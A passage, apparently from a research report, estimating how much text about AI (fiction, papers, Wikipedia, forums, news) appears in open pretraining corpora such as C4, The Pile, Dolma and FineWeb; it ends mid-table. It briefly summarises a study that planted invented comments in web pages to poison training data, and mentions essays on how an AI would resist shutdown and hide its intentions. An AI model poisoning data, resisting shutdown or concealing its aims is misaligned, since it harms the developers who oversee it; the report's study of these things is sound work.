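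Trafilatura works best on articles. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an earlier web corpus whose methods influenced FineWeb's, and cites Trafilatura's good results on blog posts and news stories as the reason for choosing it. *WCXB* (2026) compares extractors on several types of page, including forum threads, by checking whether they keep passages from the main content and drop other passages. Trafilatura kept 69.5% of the main-content passages and 6.6% of the others, while Resiliparse kept 74.5% and 22.8%. A variant, rs-trafilatura, did better overall than the original, mainly because of its results on pages that are not articles.

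Text extraction can also damage technical writing. Ma and colleagues compared trafilatura with their own extractor, which uses a small language model to decide what to keep. On a scale where 1 means a perfect copy, trafilatura scored 0.13 for code blocks and 0.61 for formulas, while their extractor scored 0.91 and 0.94. FineWeb, which uses trafilatura, is therefore likely to preserve news reports about new AI systems better than tutorials on how to build them.

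### Comments and forum threads

Much of the public argument about AI takes place in the comments below news stories. Readers of the article about the hospital robot might call it reckless, or point out that tired nurses also make mistakes. If the extractor drops the comments, the corpus keeps only the views of the journalist and the people quoted.

Trafilatura keeps comments by default but has a setting to leave them out, according to *Core functions*, a page of its documentation. Penedo and colleagues name the tool in their description of the extraction step but don't mention this setting. If they used the default, FineWeb would include the comments that trafilatura recognised. If they switched comments off, FineWeb would have far less argument between ordinary readers, and it could also lack forum replies that the tool treated as comments.

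Even an extractor that keeps comments will miss some. To study how an attacker might plant text in training data, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) replaced real comments in copies of web pages with invented ones, averaging 37.5 words, and then ran Resiliparse on the pages. About 72% of the invented comments survived, which is a rough guide to the share of genuine comments that Resiliparse keeps. The share is probably higher in WET files, where Common Crawl does not try to isolate the main text.

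These losses matter most for corpora that consist only of web pages. The Pile's threads from Hacker News, a technology forum, and Dolma's Reddit posts came from separate collections, but any forum debate about AI in FineWeb was extracted from web pages with trafilatura.

### Websites that closed to crawlers

Starting in mid-2023, many websites restricted AI companies' crawlers, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists unwanted crawlers and the pages they should not visit. The file has no legal force, but Common Crawl's bot checks it for rules that name the bot.

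Longpre and colleagues of the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, examined about 14,000 websites that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. (AI2 added RefinedWeb to Dolma in version 1.7.) They used the Internet Archive's copies of the sites to track each robots.txt file and terms-of-service page monthly from January 2016 to April 2024. They called a site restricted if its robots.txt file completely barred at least one crawler belonging to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

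The share of tokens in the three corpora that came from restricted sites rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the sites that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google announced names that sites could use to refuse AI training. The table gives the April 2024 estimates for the whole corpora, with 95% margins of error, along with the share of text from two types of site that often discuss AI.

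| Percentage of tokens | C4 | RefinedWeb | Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news sites | 11.5 ± 3.9 | 16.8 ± 10.8 | 22.9 ± 10.9 |
| From social media and forums | 5.1 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 8.9 | 14.9 ± 8.3 |
| From sites restricted by robots.txt | 5.0 ± 1.5 | 6.6 ± 2.3 | 5.6 ± 1.9 |
| From sites with restrictive terms of service | 43.2 ± 15.2 | 52.8 ± 30.3 | 52.3 ± 15.4 |

The figures describe what a crawler would have to skip if it collected the same sites again, and nothing was removed from C4 itself. The Pile, RedPajama-1T and Dolma's own snapshots also predate the change. FineWeb is the most clearly affected corpus in the timeline, and only in its snapshots from mid-2023 onwards.

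FineWeb also lost less text than the headline figures suggest, because many sites blocked OpenAI but not Common Crawl. Among C4's 2,000 largest sites, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, and those that blocked Common Crawl held 13.3%. But the paper reports that Common Crawl was blocked in 83.4% of the cases where a site blocked any other organisation on the list, which suggests more overlap. Both results can be true if the 83.4% counts sites, not tokens, and the sites that blocked others but allowed Common Crawl are unusually large. Terms of service probably had little effect on the snapshots, since most crawlers ignore them.

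News sites restricted crawling fastest. Among the largest sites in the three corpora, those with restrictions accounted for 3% of news text in 2023 and nearly 45% a year later. Forums and social media were the other main source of new restrictions, but Longpre and colleagues group them together, so their figures don't show how much Reddit contributed. FineWeb should still have plenty of newspaper stories about AI from before mid-2023. Its coverage is probably thinner for the months after the two risk statements, when newspapers wrote about AI more than ever.

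Smaller sites mostly stayed open to crawlers. In a random sample of sites, 3.4% had a restrictive robots.txt file, compared with 26.5% of the largest 2,000. An essay about AI risk on a personal website was therefore much less likely to disappear from later snapshots than a newspaper report on the same subject. Company websites and online shops also stayed open more often than newspapers, so the AI-related text in these snapshots probably includes a larger share of product announcements.

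Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2–4% of the three corpora's tokens would become restricted by April 2025. Researchers can now measure the effect of restrictions more directly with an index that Common Crawl introduced that month. It records, for every site in every crawl, how the site responded and whether it used defences against bots (English, 2025, *May/June 2025 Newsletter*). A researcher with a list of newspapers and forums that often publish text about AI could use the index to see which of them had dropped out of later snapshots.

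## Fiction about AI in books and web stories

Whether a corpus includes books as well as web pages matters more for fiction about AI than when the pages were crawled. A corpus without added books has only the stories on its web pages, such as fan fiction, free short stories and pirated novels. The crawl date matters less for fiction than for news. Nobody could write about ChatGPT before late 2022, but novelists were inventing thinking machines in the nineteenth century.

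| Corpus | Book sources | Period of the books | Other sources of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, full | Books3, BookCorpus2, PG-19 | up to 2020 | subtitles, web pages |
| The Pile without Books3 | BookCorpus2, PG-19 | before 1919, and about 2008 to 2020 | subtitles, web pages |
| RedPajama-1T with Books3 | Books3, PG-19 | up to 2020 | web pages |
| RedPajama-1T without Books3 | PG-19 | before 1919 | web pages |
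| Dolma | Project Gutenberg | mostly before 1928 | Reddit posts, web pages |
| C4, RedPajama-V2, FineWeb | none | none | web pages |

### Genres in Books3 and BookCorpus2

Books3 contains about 197,000 books, an estimate from dividing its size by the average document length that Gao and colleagues report. The files have no labels for title or author, so The Atlantic's *Revealed* (2023) identified books by extracting their ISBNs, the numbers assigned to editions of books, and looking them up in an online database. It identified more than 170,000 books, of which roughly one-third were fiction.

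Most of the books came out in the 20 years before the article, but the stories may be older. An ISBN belongs to an edition, so a 2008 paperback of a robot novel from the 1950s counts as a book from 2008.

The Atlantic names some of the novelists in Books3, including Stephen King and Margaret Atwood, but gives no figure for science fiction. Authors' names are a poor substitute for a count because some authors write in several genres. L. Ron Hubbard, who has 102 pulp novels in Books3, wrote westerns and sea adventures as well as science fiction. Publishers give books standard subject codes, including one for science fiction, so a researcher with a copy of Books3 could use the ISBNs to look up these codes and count the science-fiction titles.

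*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) examines BookCorpus2 and the original BookCorpus of 2014, and includes a count of BookCorpus2 by genre. Both collections come from Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books, where authors apparently choose the genre labels themselves. The table gives the percentage of books with each label.

| Genre label | Original BookCorpus | BookCorpus2 | All books listed on Smashwords, April 2021 |
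|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 26.1 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Fantasy | 13.6 | 17.2 | 10.6 |
| Science fiction | 7.5 | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| Adventure | 3.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| Thriller | 5.9 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Horror | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Science fiction is almost twice as common in BookCorpus2 as in the original BookCorpus or on Smashwords as a whole. The original took only free books of at least 20,000 words, and BookCorpus2 followed the same approach, so this rule is unlikely to explain the difference. The length limit excludes most single short stories, a common form for robot fiction.

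A book can also have more than one label, since the percentages for all sixteen labels in BookCorpus2 add up to about 110%. A love story on a starship, for example, may count as both romance and science fiction. The 13.3% therefore includes every book with a science-fiction label, even if the book is mainly another genre.

### What a date limit leaves out

PG-19 contains only books published before 1919, so it misses Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial factory workers revolt and kill almost all of humanity. The play gave English the word "robot". PG-19 also misses nearly all the fiction that shaped the modern idea of AI, from Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

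Older books also have artificial characters. In Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master" (1899), a chess-playing machine appears to kill its inventor after losing a game. L. Frank Baum's Oz books have Tik-Tok, a friendly clockwork man. Project Gutenberg has both, so PG-19 probably does too. But a search for "robot" would find neither, and a search for "computer" would mostly find mentions of people who did calculations for a living. Any keyword count that includes PG-19 needs older terms such as "automaton" and "mechanical man".

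The date limit matters most for RedPajama-1T without Books3, whose modern AI fiction has to come from web pages.

Dolma's Gutenberg collection is more recent than PG-19 and has roughly twice as many books. AI2 took it from the Gutenberg archive of April 2023 and kept about 56,000 books in English. US copyright on books from the 1920s lasts 95 years, so by then everything published before 1928 was in the public domain, including the first English translation of *R.U.R.*, from 1923.

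Dolma should also contain some science fiction from mid-century magazines. Stories published in the United States before 1964 lost their copyright after 28 years if nobody renewed it, and many magazine stories lost theirs this way. Project Gutenberg has put a large number of them online. One is Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), about war machines that build new versions of themselves and learn to pass for humans. AI2 removed only books that failed its language filter or had exactly the same title as another book, so most of these stories should have been kept.

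This follows from how AI2 built the collection, not from a list of its titles. A quick check would be to search Dolma v1.7 with infini-gram for an unusual sentence from "Second Variety", although a match could also come from a web page.

The magazine stories would make up a tiny part of Dolma in any case. A thousand stories of 10,000 words each would come to about 15 million tokens, which is 0.25% of the 6 billion Gutenberg tokens in Dolma v1.6 and 0.0005% of the whole corpus.

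### An estimate of science fiction in The Pile

The available figures allow a rough estimate of how much science fiction The Pile's book collections contain. For each collection, the calculation is

science-fiction tokens = bytes × tokens per byte × science-fiction share × passes

where "passes" is the number of times the collection occurs in one training run through The Pile. It rests on these assumptions:

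- Book prose has about 0.25 tokens per byte. This is lower than the 0.293 that Gao and colleagues give for The Pile as a whole, which includes code and formulas.
- One-third of the text in Books3 is fiction, as with the titles The Atlantic identified.
- One-tenth of the fiction in Books3 is science fiction. Nobody has published this figure, so the calculation uses a value between the shares for the original BookCorpus and BookCorpus2, with 5% and 15% as the low and high cases.
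- Science fiction makes up 13.3% of the text in BookCorpus2, the same as its share of the books.
- Science fiction makes up 1% of PG-19. This is a guess, with 0% and 2% as the low and high cases.

| Collection | Tokens in one copy (billions) | Science-fiction share | Science-fiction tokens in one copy (billions) | Passes | Science-fiction tokens as trained (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 27.1 | 3.3% | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
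| BookCorpus2 | 1.7 | 13.3% | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.34 |
| PG-19 | 2.9 | 1% | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| All three | 31.7 | 3.7% | 1.16 | – | 1.77 |

In one run through The Pile, a model sees about 1.8 billion tokens of science fiction from books (1.0 billion in the low case, 2.5 billion in the high case) out of about 395 billion. That is roughly 0.45% of the text, or between 0.26% and 0.64%.

Only part of this is AI fiction. Many science-fiction novels are about aliens, time travel or life after a plague, and have no artificial character. No audit gives the proportion that have one. If it were a quarter, The Pile's books would contain about 440 million training tokens of AI fiction, or 0.11% of the total. The low case with a proportion of one-tenth gives 100 million tokens, and the high case with one-half gives 1.3 billion. The true figure is probably in the hundreds of millions. These estimates count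 whole novels, including chapters in which no artificial character appears.

The estimate leaves out AI fiction that has a different genre label, such as a thriller about a computer that takes over a power station. It also leaves out film and television subtitles, which make up about twice as much of The Pile's training text as BookCorpus2. The subtitles probably include many well-known films about machines, but they rarely identify the speaker, so a robot's lines may appear in the training text without any sign that a robot is speaking.

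A genre's share of titles can also differ from its share of text. Bandy and Vincent found that the top 10% of authors by word count wrote 59% of the words in the free books on Smashwords. A few prolific authors could therefore push science fiction's share of BookCorpus2's text well above 13.3% if they write science fiction, or well below it if they write romance.

The calculation is more reliable for showing how much the total depends on Books3. Without Books3, the total falls from 1.8 billion tokens to about 0.4 billion, and the share of training tokens from 0.45% to 0.12%. More than 80% of what remains comes from BookCorpus2, which accounts for less than 1% of The Pile's training bytes. A model trained on The Pile without Books3 would therefore get most of its modern science-fiction books from self-published authors.

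The same assumptions give much lower shares for the other corpora that have books. In RedPajama-1T with Books3, science fiction from books would be about 0.07% of the tokens. This is lower than in The Pile because RedPajama-1T is much larger and has only one copy of each collection. For Dolma v1.6, even 2% of the Gutenberg text would be 0.004% of the corpus, less than a hundredth of The Pile's share.

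### Stories on web pages and Reddit

Web pages could make up for some of this difference, but nobody has measured how much. FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens, so it would match the amount of science fiction in one copy of The Pile's books if one token in 13,000 came from science-fiction stories. That seems likely, given how much fan fiction and other free fiction is online. Matching The Pile's share of 0.45% would take about 67 billion tokens, or nearly half a million novels as long as the average book in Books3. FineWeb probably has more science fiction than The Pile in total, but probably less per token.

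FineWeb's repeated pages also affect the comparison, because web stories often stay unchanged at the same address for many years and FineWeb can have a copy from each snapshot. It could therefore have far fewer different stories than you would expect from the amount of science-fiction text in it.

*Fiction Sentence Expansion and Enhancement via Focused Objective and Novelty Curve Sampling* (2019) describes an older collection of about 600 million words of twentieth-century fiction by published authors. All of it was scraped from the web, so it gives an idea of what was available online. Speculative fiction, which includes science fiction and fantasy, made up 45% of the collection, or about 270 million words (perhaps 360 million tokens).

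The 45% share of speculative fiction may not hold for all fiction on the web, because the collection included only proofread text by published authors, and science fiction fans may have been unusually willing to scan and correct their favourite books. It is also unclear whether Common Crawl copied the same pages. But the finding does show that a corpus without a book collection can still contain published novels.

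Web fiction is also likely to reach a corpus in pieces. Fan-fiction sites often put each chapter on its own page, so a thirty-chapter novel becomes thirty documents, and a filter may keep some and drop others. Books3 has the whole novel in one document, but this advantage is reduced because models of that period could not process a whole novel at once. GPT-J, which was trained on The Pile, processes at most 2,048 tokens at a time, and the average book in Books3 has about 138,000. Many of its training excerpts must therefore show a character speaking or acting without the earlier chapter that identifies the character as a machine.

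Plot summaries and reviews are another common kind of text about fictional AIs. A summary is a borderline case of AI fiction because it tells the story, but only in outline. Both summaries and reviews can teach a model the plot. C4 could lack the text of *R.U.R.* and still have many descriptions of robots wiping out humanity, because Wikipedia and theatre websites describe the play. A date limit on books therefore limits a model's exposure to the prose of later stories much more than its knowledge of their plots.

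Dolma also includes posts from Reddit, where users share original stories on several large forums. AI2 collected posts from December 2005 to March 2023, so a few of the stories could be about ChatGPT. It kept posts of up to 40,000 characters, roughly 7,000 words, which is long enough for a complete short story.

AI2 also made each post and comment a separate document, after finding that test models trained this way did better than models trained on whole threads. This affects a popular form of Reddit fiction in which one user suggests an idea, such as "The last robot on Earth receives a letter", and others reply with stories. Dolma would usually lose the suggestion, because it excludes opening posts shorter than 400 characters, but it would keep a story that had at least 500 characters and three votes.

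### Narrative features in Dolma

*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of storytelling in any of the five corpora. It scores about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma v1.7 on 12 features of narrative. The passages come from about 3.7 million documents.

The features cover characters, settings and events. One is focalization, or how much a passage presents events from a character's perspective. "The robot crossed the yard" would score low, while "It hated the yard in winter, when the gravel got into its joints" would score high. Another is conflict, which can be between characters, within a character, or with an institution or the physical environment. Others include emotion, sensory detail, how firmly a passage is set in a particular time and place, and how many events it contains.

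To get the scores, the researchers first rated 400 passages by hand and used these ratings to test three large language models. One of the models, Gemma, then labeled passages to train two much smaller classifiers, which scored all 13 million passages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the classifiers' agreement with the human ratings was 0.78 for focalization and 0.72 for conflict, almost as high as the agreement between two people rating the same passages (0.80 and 0.77).

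Reddit and Project Gutenberg scored high on focalization and conflict but lower on how clearly a passage is set in time. Wikipedia had the opposite profile. If plot summaries follow Wikipedia's general pattern, they mostly describe what a fictional machine did rather than what it thought or felt. A model would then get much more of the machine's point of view from the novel than from the summary.

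A high score does not mean that a text is fiction, though. Personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high on focalization, as did creative writing. Much of Reddit consists of people describing their own lives, and one of the example passages is about forgiving an abusive mother. Reddit and creative writing were also among the categories with the most varied scores, and both varied more than the sample as a whole. Adding more Reddit text to a corpus would therefore not reliably add more stories, including stories about robots.

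The study's sample cannot be used to estimate how much of Dolma is narrative, because the researchers deliberately collected more narrative than a random sample would contain. They required about three-quarters of the passages to score above 50% on an initial test for narrative and drew the rest without this test. Project Gutenberg also supplied 2% of the passages, about ten times its share of Dolma's tokens. Johnson and colleagues point out that comparisons between sources are still informative, but the overall amounts do not apply to Dolma. Even in this sample, most documents scored near the minimum on every feature concerned with characters, so Dolma's overall average is probably even lower.

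Johnson and colleagues published the passages with their scores and Dolma document numbers, but they did not study AI as a theme. A researcher could search the passages for artificial characters and test whether stories more often take the machine's point of view or present it as a threat seen by human characters. A three-sentence passage is often too short to show whether the narrator is a person or a robot, so the researcher would also have to check the full documents.

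## Discussion of AI risk and AI research in papers, encyclopedias, forums and news

Most technical writing about AI is in academic papers, which only The Pile, RedPajama-1T and Dolma include in bulk. Discussion of AI risk comes from more varied sources, including specialist forums, Wikipedia and journalism. The forums have the most detailed arguments, but even on very generous assumptions their text makes up less than 0.1% of any of the five corpora. In C4, Dolma and FineWeb, more of the text about the dangers of AI probably comes from newspapers and general websites than from people who study the problem full time.

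### Academic papers

Machine learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive. The Pile has about 1.26 million arXiv papers and includes each one twice, which comes to about 43 billion tokens, or 10.8% of the text in one training run. RedPajama-1T includes a later collection of arXiv papers once, which comes to about 28 billion tokens (2.3%).

The 12% figure for arxiv.org in RedPajama probably covers little more than the corpus's arXiv papers and its copy of C4. Elazar and colleagues found 15,658,463 websites in RedPajama and 15,668,300 in C4, almost the same number, although RedPajama has several times as much web text. By their method of counting, C4 has 154 billion tokens and the arXiv papers have roughly 22 billion, so arXiv would be about 12.5% of the two combined.

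Most arXiv papers are not about AI. Gao and colleagues describe them as mainly in mathematics, computer science and physics. Computer science grew faster than the other two fields in the 2010s, so it makes up a larger share of the arXiv papers in RedPajama than of those in The Pile.

Dolma's papers come from peS2o, a collection AI2 made from its academic search engine, Semantic Scholar. It covers every field, including medicine and biology, where researchers publish far more papers than in computer science. Elazar and colleagues found that some papers in peS2o are older than the internet, so its AI research probably includes work on the rule-based systems of earlier decades.

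AI2 lists 38.8 million documents from Semantic Scholar in Dolma v1.6. The version of peS2o that Elazar and colleagues analysed has 8.2 million documents averaging about 5,300 tokens, which is the length of a paper. The other 30 million or so in Dolma are titles with abstracts. These contain only a small part of the text, so document share would be a poor measure of AI research in Dolma.

The table gives a rough estimate of the AI research text in these collections, based on the assumption that one-third of computer science text is about AI. The computer science shares are also round-number assumptions and could easily be wrong by half.

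| Corpus | Papers | Tokens in papers (billions) | Assumed computer science share | AI research tokens (billions) | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, as trained | arXiv, up to 2020 | 43 | 15% | 2.1 | 0.54% |
| RedPajama-1T | arXiv, up to 2023 | 28 | 20% | 1.9 | 0.16% |
| Dolma v1.6 | peS2o | 70 | 10% | 2.3 | 0.08% |

The three corpora have similar amounts of AI research, but it makes up about seven times as large a share of The Pile as of Dolma v1.6. Dolma v1.7 also includes RedPajama's arXiv papers, so it contains some papers twice, once from each collection.

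Very little of this text discusses AI risk, even where the word "risk" appears, because in machine learning it often means a model's average error. Exceptions include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which discusses problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to cross the room faster. The paper is on arXiv, so The Pile and RedPajama-1T should both have the full text.

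The Pile also has about 34,000 open-access papers from PhilPapers, a philosophy database. Philosophers have long argued about whether machines can think and whether a robot could deserve moral consideration, and some have written about the dangers of superintelligence. The Pile includes these papers twice, but they make up only about 0.35% of its training tokens. If one paper in a hundred were about AI, training on the Pile would include about 14 million tokens from those papers.

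C4, RedPajama-V2 and FineWeb have no separate collection of papers. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes a general move from combining chosen sources to crawling the web, as developers came to need trillions of tokens. A crawled corpus probably contains fewer full papers on AI. ArXiv has mostly published papers as PDF files, while these three corpora use ordinary web pages, so they are more likely to include a paper's abstract than its full text. Some open-access journals publish whole papers as web pages, but many of these journals are in medicine and biology.

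There is another explanation for a test result that seems to show that FineWeb has hardly any papers. Penedo and colleagues measured how well a model trained on FineWeb predicts text from other sources, using samples from *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark made for such comparisons. They report the result as perplexity. A perplexity of 32 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely tokens.

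| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers from RedPajama | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Papers from Dolma (peS2o) | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia from Dolma | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Reddit from Dolma | 23.8 | 29.9 |

The model trained on FineWeb did badly on arXiv papers but predicted the papers in peS2o about as well as it predicted Wikipedia. RedPajama's arXiv papers are in LaTeX, a typesetting language full of commands and symbols, while peS2o is plain text. The poor result on arXiv therefore mostly shows that FineWeb has little LaTeX. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on both sets of papers and worse on Reddit, so selecting educational pages probably increased the share of academic writing.

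### Wikipedia

The Pile, RedPajama-1T and Dolma each include a separate copy of Wikipedia. The other corpora have only the Wikipedia pages that Common Crawl collected, but there can be many of them. The Washington Post (2023) ranked the websites in C4 by number of tokens, and Wikipedia came second.

Several kinds of Wikipedia article deal with dangerous AI. Some explain ideas such as existential risk from AI and instrumental convergence, the theory that AIs with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Others are biographies of people who have warned about AI. Fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 and Skynet have their own articles, and thousands of films and novels have plot summaries. Wikipedia also has a lot of text about AI research, such as its articles on types of neural network.

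A corpus's Wikipedia articles can mention only events that happened before they were copied. *Dated Data* (2024) dates The Pile's copy to March 2020, two months before OpenAI presented GPT-3. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a financial language model whose developers considered the Wikipedia text in both The Pile and C4 out of date and added a copy from July 2022. Dolma v1.7 gained no Wikipedia articles from RefinedWeb, the second web corpus that AI2 added, because RefinedWeb excludes wikipedia.org.

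Some corpora give Wikipedia extra weight by repeating it. The table shows how many of every billion training tokens would come from a 10,000-token Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI.

| Corpus | Copies of the article | Tokens per billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, as trained | 3 | 76 |
| C4 | 1, if Common Crawl copied the page | 64 |
| FineWeb | up to 96, one per snapshot | up to 64 |
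| Dolma v1.7, as trained | 2 | 12 |
| RedPajama-1T | 1 | 8 |

For The Pile, Dolma and RedPajama-1T, the table counts only the separate copy of Wikipedia, not any copies among their web pages. C4 is about 96 times smaller than FineWeb, so one copy in C4 has as much weight as 96 in FineWeb. The three copies in The Pile are identical, but FineWeb's would differ because editors kept changing the article between snapshots.

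Repeating Wikipedia gives encyclopedic accounts of AI risk, which tend to report who believes what, more weight relative to newspaper columns and blog posts that argue for one side. It does not change the balance between Wikipedia's own articles, so the article on Skynet gains as much weight as the one on linear regression.

### Forums

Much of the specialist discussion of AI risk takes place on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, AI and related subjects. It relaunched in late 2017 after several quiet years. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for more technical posts, launched in 2018, less than a year before the crawl used to build C4.

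The Washington Post published a tool for looking up any website in its ranking of C4. In *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, Willison used it to look up simonwillison.net, a well-known programming blog, which has 189,767 tokens in C4, about 0.0001% of the corpus, and ranks 106,649th of 15 million websites. By Elazar and colleagues' count, half of the websites in C4 have fewer than 964 tokens, and only 1% have more than 137,117. A specialist forum with a hundred long essays in C4 could easily be in the top 1% of websites and still supply only about a millionth of the text.

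A researcher could count C4's documents from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum without downloading the corpus. The public dataset *c4 en urls* lists the addresses of C4's pages and can be searched for the forums' names. Counting them in FineWeb would take more work. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides page counts by website for 96 Common Crawl snapshots. These counts are from before any filtering, so they could only set an upper limit on the number of LessWrong pages in FineWeb.

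The Pile could have a LessWrong essay from either of two sources. One is its collection of Common Crawl pages, which, according to *Dated Data*, comes from 22 randomly chosen chunks out of 3,679. That is a sample of 0.6%. An essay that Common Crawl had copied in 30 different snapshots would have about a one-in-six chance of being in the sample at least once:

1 − (1 − 22/3,679)^30 ≈ 0.16

The other source is OpenWebText2, where popularity matters much more. It covers pages that Reddit users linked to up to April 2020, if the links had a combined score of at least 3, according to EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*. An essay on superintelligence that readers shared and voted for on Reddit should be in this collection, which The Pile includes twice. A technical post that nobody shared could get into The Pile only through the Common Crawl sample, and the chance of that is small. The Pile's AI risk essays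 are therefore probably those that interested a wider audience.

The Pile also has about 830,000 discussion threads from Hacker News, which make up about 0.6% of its training tokens. Gao and colleagues note that the site's users tend to share articles about computer science and entrepreneurship, so AI should come up more often than on most forums. The threads contain the users' comments but not the articles. Their AI-related text is probably a mix of technical questions, company news and arguments about whether the latest system is dangerous or overrated.

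### An upper estimate for specialist safety writing

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of papers, forum posts and other texts on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The collection, called the Alignment Research Dataset, gives an idea of how much specialist writing on AI safety these corpora could contain. It has 53.6 million words, or 89.2 million tokens, which is about as much text as 650 average-length books in Books3.

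The dataset covers more than AI risk. It has 28,252 posts from LessWrong, which also includes posts about psychology, statistics and running meetings, and only 2,138 from the Alignment Forum. It also contains texts on other subjects for comparison. Because of this breadth, it works well as an upper estimate of the amount of AI risk discussion in corpora from before 2022.

The next table shows the share of each corpus that the dataset would make up if all its texts were included. The last column assumes that each text occurs as many times as is reasonably possible given how the corpus was built. In The Pile, for example, an essay could occur twice in OpenWebText2 and once among the Common Crawl pages.

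| Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Share with one copy | Assumed maximum copies | Share with maximum copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 156 | 0.057% | 1 | 0.057% |
| The Pile, as trained | 395 | 0.023% | 3 | 0.068% |
| RedPajama-1T | 1,200 | 0.007% | 6 | 0.045% |
| Dolma v1.6 | 3,059 | 0.003% | 2 | 0.006% |
| FineWeb, 2024 release | 15,000 | 0.0006% | 96 | 0.057% |

The true shares must be much lower for most of these corpora. C4 cannot include anything written after April 2019, and a single Common Crawl snapshot copies only some of a website's pages. If C4 contained a tenth of the dataset, specialist safety writing would make up about 0.006% of C4, or 9 million tokens. FineWeb could contain 96 copies of an essay only if the essay was already online in 2013.

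The 2022 dataset leaves out a lot of later writing, which matters for FineWeb and other recent corpora. *lesswrong 260509*, a copy of LessWrong from 2026, has 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. If posts average 2,000 tokens and comments 150, which are guesses, it has about 230 million tokens, over two and a half times as many as the entire 2022 dataset. Volunteers have continued the original collection as StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, but one of its maintainers wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that the public copy was out of date. Even if the specialist literature were five times as large as in 2022, one copy of it would be 0.003% of FineWeb.

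AI research text is far more common than specialist writing on AI safety. The Pile has an estimated 2.1 billion training tokens of AI research from arXiv alone, about eight times the most that safety writing could contribute. The gap reflects the sizes of the two fields. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, another LessWrong post, 15,920 authors submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019.

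### News and general opinion

None of the five corpora has a direct copy of a newspaper's archive. *Dated Data* points out that open pretraining corpora get their New York Times articles only from Common Crawl. But Common Crawl contains a lot of journalism. Five of the ten largest websites in C4 are news outlets: The New York Times (4th), the Los Angeles Times (6th), The Guardian (7th), Forbes (8th) and HuffPost (9th).

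Elazar and colleagues found that The New York Times supplied more pages to C4 than any other website, but less than 0.05% of the total. Longpre and colleagues estimate that news sites together supply about 11.5% of C4's tokens, or roughly 18 billion. If one in every 200 of those tokens came from discussion of AI risk, general news would supply as much text on the subject as the entire Alignment Research Dataset contains. If C4 includes only a tenth of the dataset, one in 2,000 would be enough to match that portion.

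In larger corpora, an even smaller share of news text would have to be about AI to match a full copy of the dataset. If news sites supply 22.9% of Dolma, as Longpre and colleagues estimated, that share is one token in 7,900. For FineWeb, it is one in 28,000 if news is as common there as the 16.8% they found in RefinedWeb. AI made up a far larger share of newspaper coverage than either of these in 2023.

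Specialist writing could come closest to general news in quantity in The Pile. Web pages make up less than a quarter of its training tokens, and those from OpenWebText2 favour what Reddit users liked. News is still well represented. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, reports that content from a group of major publishers makes up 12.04% of OpenWebText2. The organisation has an interest in showing that AI companies depend on its members' work, but the figure is plausible for pages that Reddit users chose to share. If it holds for the amount of text, these publishers alone supply about 1% of The Pile's training tokens, nearly 15 times the most that the Alignment Research Dataset could supply.

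People who are neither journalists nor specialists also publish opinions about AI. The Washington Post found more than half a million personal blogs in C4, which accounted for 3.8% of the tokens from websites it could categorize. Medium, where anyone can publish an essay, is the 46th-largest site in the corpus. The largest categories were business and industry (16%) and technology (15%). Many of their pages about AI are probably product descriptions, investment advice and how-to guides, where the main risk discussed is that a company will adopt AI too slowly.

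News reports and specialist essays also tend to cover different dangers. In 2019, newspapers were more likely to write about a fatal accident with a self-driving car, a biased hiring program or robots taking jobs than about an AI that deceives its developers during training. When they did report that AI might escape human control, they often quoted a famous person's warning in a sentence or two and explained little of the reasoning. A LessWrong essay might explain in 5,000 words why a machine would resist being switched off and how it might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. A count that put both kinds of text under "AI risk" would miss this difference, which could matter if the way text describes AI affects a model's behaviour.

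## Dialogue between people and with machines

All five corpora contain plenty of dialogue, but nearly all of it is between people. The Pile supplies about 40 billion tokens of chat, subtitles, forum threads and answered questions in one training run, but it does not contain the best-known assistant phrase, "as an AI language model". The phrase occurs 742 times in the 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma v1.7. Most conversations between a person and a machine in the corpora from before ChatGPT are probably from fiction.

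### Conversation between people

Conversation can teach a model that speakers take turns and that a reply depends on what the other person just said. Šekrst notes that a base model given a question may continue with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text. To learn to answer, it needs documents in which questions and their answers appear together.

The table lists the main sources of dialogue that the corpus makers added to their web data. The figures for The Pile include repeated passes.

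| Corpus | Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of corpus | What one document contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
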